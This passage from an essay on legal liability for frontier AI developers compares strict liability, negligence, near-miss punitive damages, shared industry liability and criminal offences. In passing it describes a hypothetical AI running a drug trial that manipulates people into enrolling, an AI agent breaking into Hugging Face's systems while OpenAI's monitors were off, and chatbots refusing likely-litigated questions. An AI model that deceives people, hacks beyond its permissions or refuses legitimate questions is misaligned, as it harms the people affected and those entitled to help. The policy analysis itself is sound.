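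The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states that the nonprofit published in July, follows Weil's approach for the worst cases. It would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer couldn't argue in its defense that the model had acted autonomously. If several developers helped create the model, each would be liable for the whole harm but could seek contribution from the others according to how much each had caused. The institute's main argument for dropping proof of fault, in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), is that victims can't see the design and safety decisions made inside a lab.

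Ten deaths fall below this bill's threshold, so the families in the hospital case could sue under it only if the loss of the hospital's network counted as a disruption of critical infrastructure. The company would then owe them $10 million, whether or not its testing had been adequate. The bill exempts users and passive investors, though the families could still sue the hospital and Fund A for negligence. The bill doesn't require developers to carry insurance, so if the company was insolvent and no other developer had worked on the model, strict liability would add nothing to what the families could collect.

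OpenAI supported nearly the opposite approach in April 2026. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois bill that would protect developers from some lawsuits over harms on a similar scale if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. Victims of a company that was careless but not reckless could then have to bear the cost themselves.

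### Lost benefits and unpayable bills

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that AI companies would have to pay for all the harm their products cause but would earn only part of the value they create. Suppose a medical chatbot prevents $100 million worth of harm a year, causes $10 million worth through reasonable but mistaken diagnoses, and earns its maker $5 million. If the maker has to pay for every mistake, it loses $5 million a year and will probably withdraw a useful product.

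Weil has proposed subsidies for AI that benefits the wider public. Ramakrishnan answers that even a heavily subsidised company would gain by making its chatbot refuse the questions most likely to get it sued.

Even a law limited to catastrophes can have this problem. The Future of Life Institute bill adds up all the deaths that a developer's models cause within twelve months. A chatbot that gave medical advice to hundreds of millions of people could cause 100 deaths through scattered mistakes while saving thousands of lives. Counting only deaths from a single event, or from the same fault in the model, would serve the bill's purpose better.

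Strict liability also deters less when the harm exceeds the company's assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a company worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The other is more profitable but has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt the company, so strict liability gives it no financial reason to choose the safer release. Negligence law gives it some reason, because a company that chose the safer release might persuade a jury that it had taken reasonable care.

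Weil accepts that no court could collect damages after the worst disasters, so he wants companies to pay for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The developer would compensate them and also pay punitive damages for the risk that such a deceptive system would have caused a far larger disaster.

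This works only if near misses are common. Suppose a company and its insurers could pay at most $10 billion per incident. If there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, charging $10 billion for each could make companies take account of a $10 trillion harm. With only ten near misses, the limit would be $100 billion. Weil says that other kinds of regulation may be necessary if near misses turn out to be rare. Somebody also has to sue, and Hugging Face, the victim of the best-known near miss so far, chose to work with OpenAI instead.

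*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a leading AI company caused a catastrophe it couldn't pay for, the other leading companies would cover the shortfall in proportion to how risky each of them was. Victims would receive more, and each company would have a reason to watch what the others were doing. However, a company might take more risks if its rivals had to pay. Friedman's simplest remedy is to make them pay only after the company has used up its own money.

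A harder problem is how to measure risk. Friedman suggests a formula based on factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. These mostly measure how big a company is, so a large, careful lab could owe more than a small, reckless one. A lab might even have to pay for a release it had publicly opposed. That could be a sensible way to fund compensation, but the payment wouldn't mean that the lab was to blame.

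Even the whole industry may not have enough money to compensate the victims of a catastrophe. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. For nuclear power, American law caps liability at the insurance available to the industry, but Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that capping what operators pay doesn't limit the harm an accident can do. For the largest risks, compensation can't replace rules that prevent the harm.

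### Convicting a company

Damages can also let a company treat harm as a business expense. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, argues that only a criminal conviction publicly marks the company's conduct as wrong. But most serious crimes require a guilty mind, and when an AI agent breaks into a computer system, perhaps nobody at the company has one. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would solve this by treating the agent's conduct as the company's own. Slabe objects that the company's guilt would then not depend on how good its precautions were.

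Slabe prefers an offence modelled on a 2023 British law against failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system had caused harm above a certain threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it, including for internal use. The company would escape conviction if it proved it had taken reasonable precautions. OpenAI would find this defence difficult after the July break-in because it had left its monitors off.

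Whether prosecutors could bring that case would depend on how much harm the law required. The damage at Hugging Face was fairly small. A high threshold would let a careless company escape prosecution through luck, but a low one would lead to trials over minor accidents.

Slabe also uses the defence to answer the objection that companies would be punished without fault. He thinks strict liability can be right for compensation, but that convicting a company that did everything it could would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express. A court might still convict a careful company that kept poor records, because the company has to prove its own care. That risk seems tolerable for a company testing agents that can hack, since it can keep good records more easily than a prosecutor can reconstruct what happened.

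A fine would still fall on people who did nothing wrong, including pension savers whose index funds hold the company's shares. If the company was close to bankruptcy, a large fine might also leave less money for its victims. Slabe mentions two penalties that avoid most of these problems. A court could order the company to withdraw the model, or make it run a safety programme under supervision.
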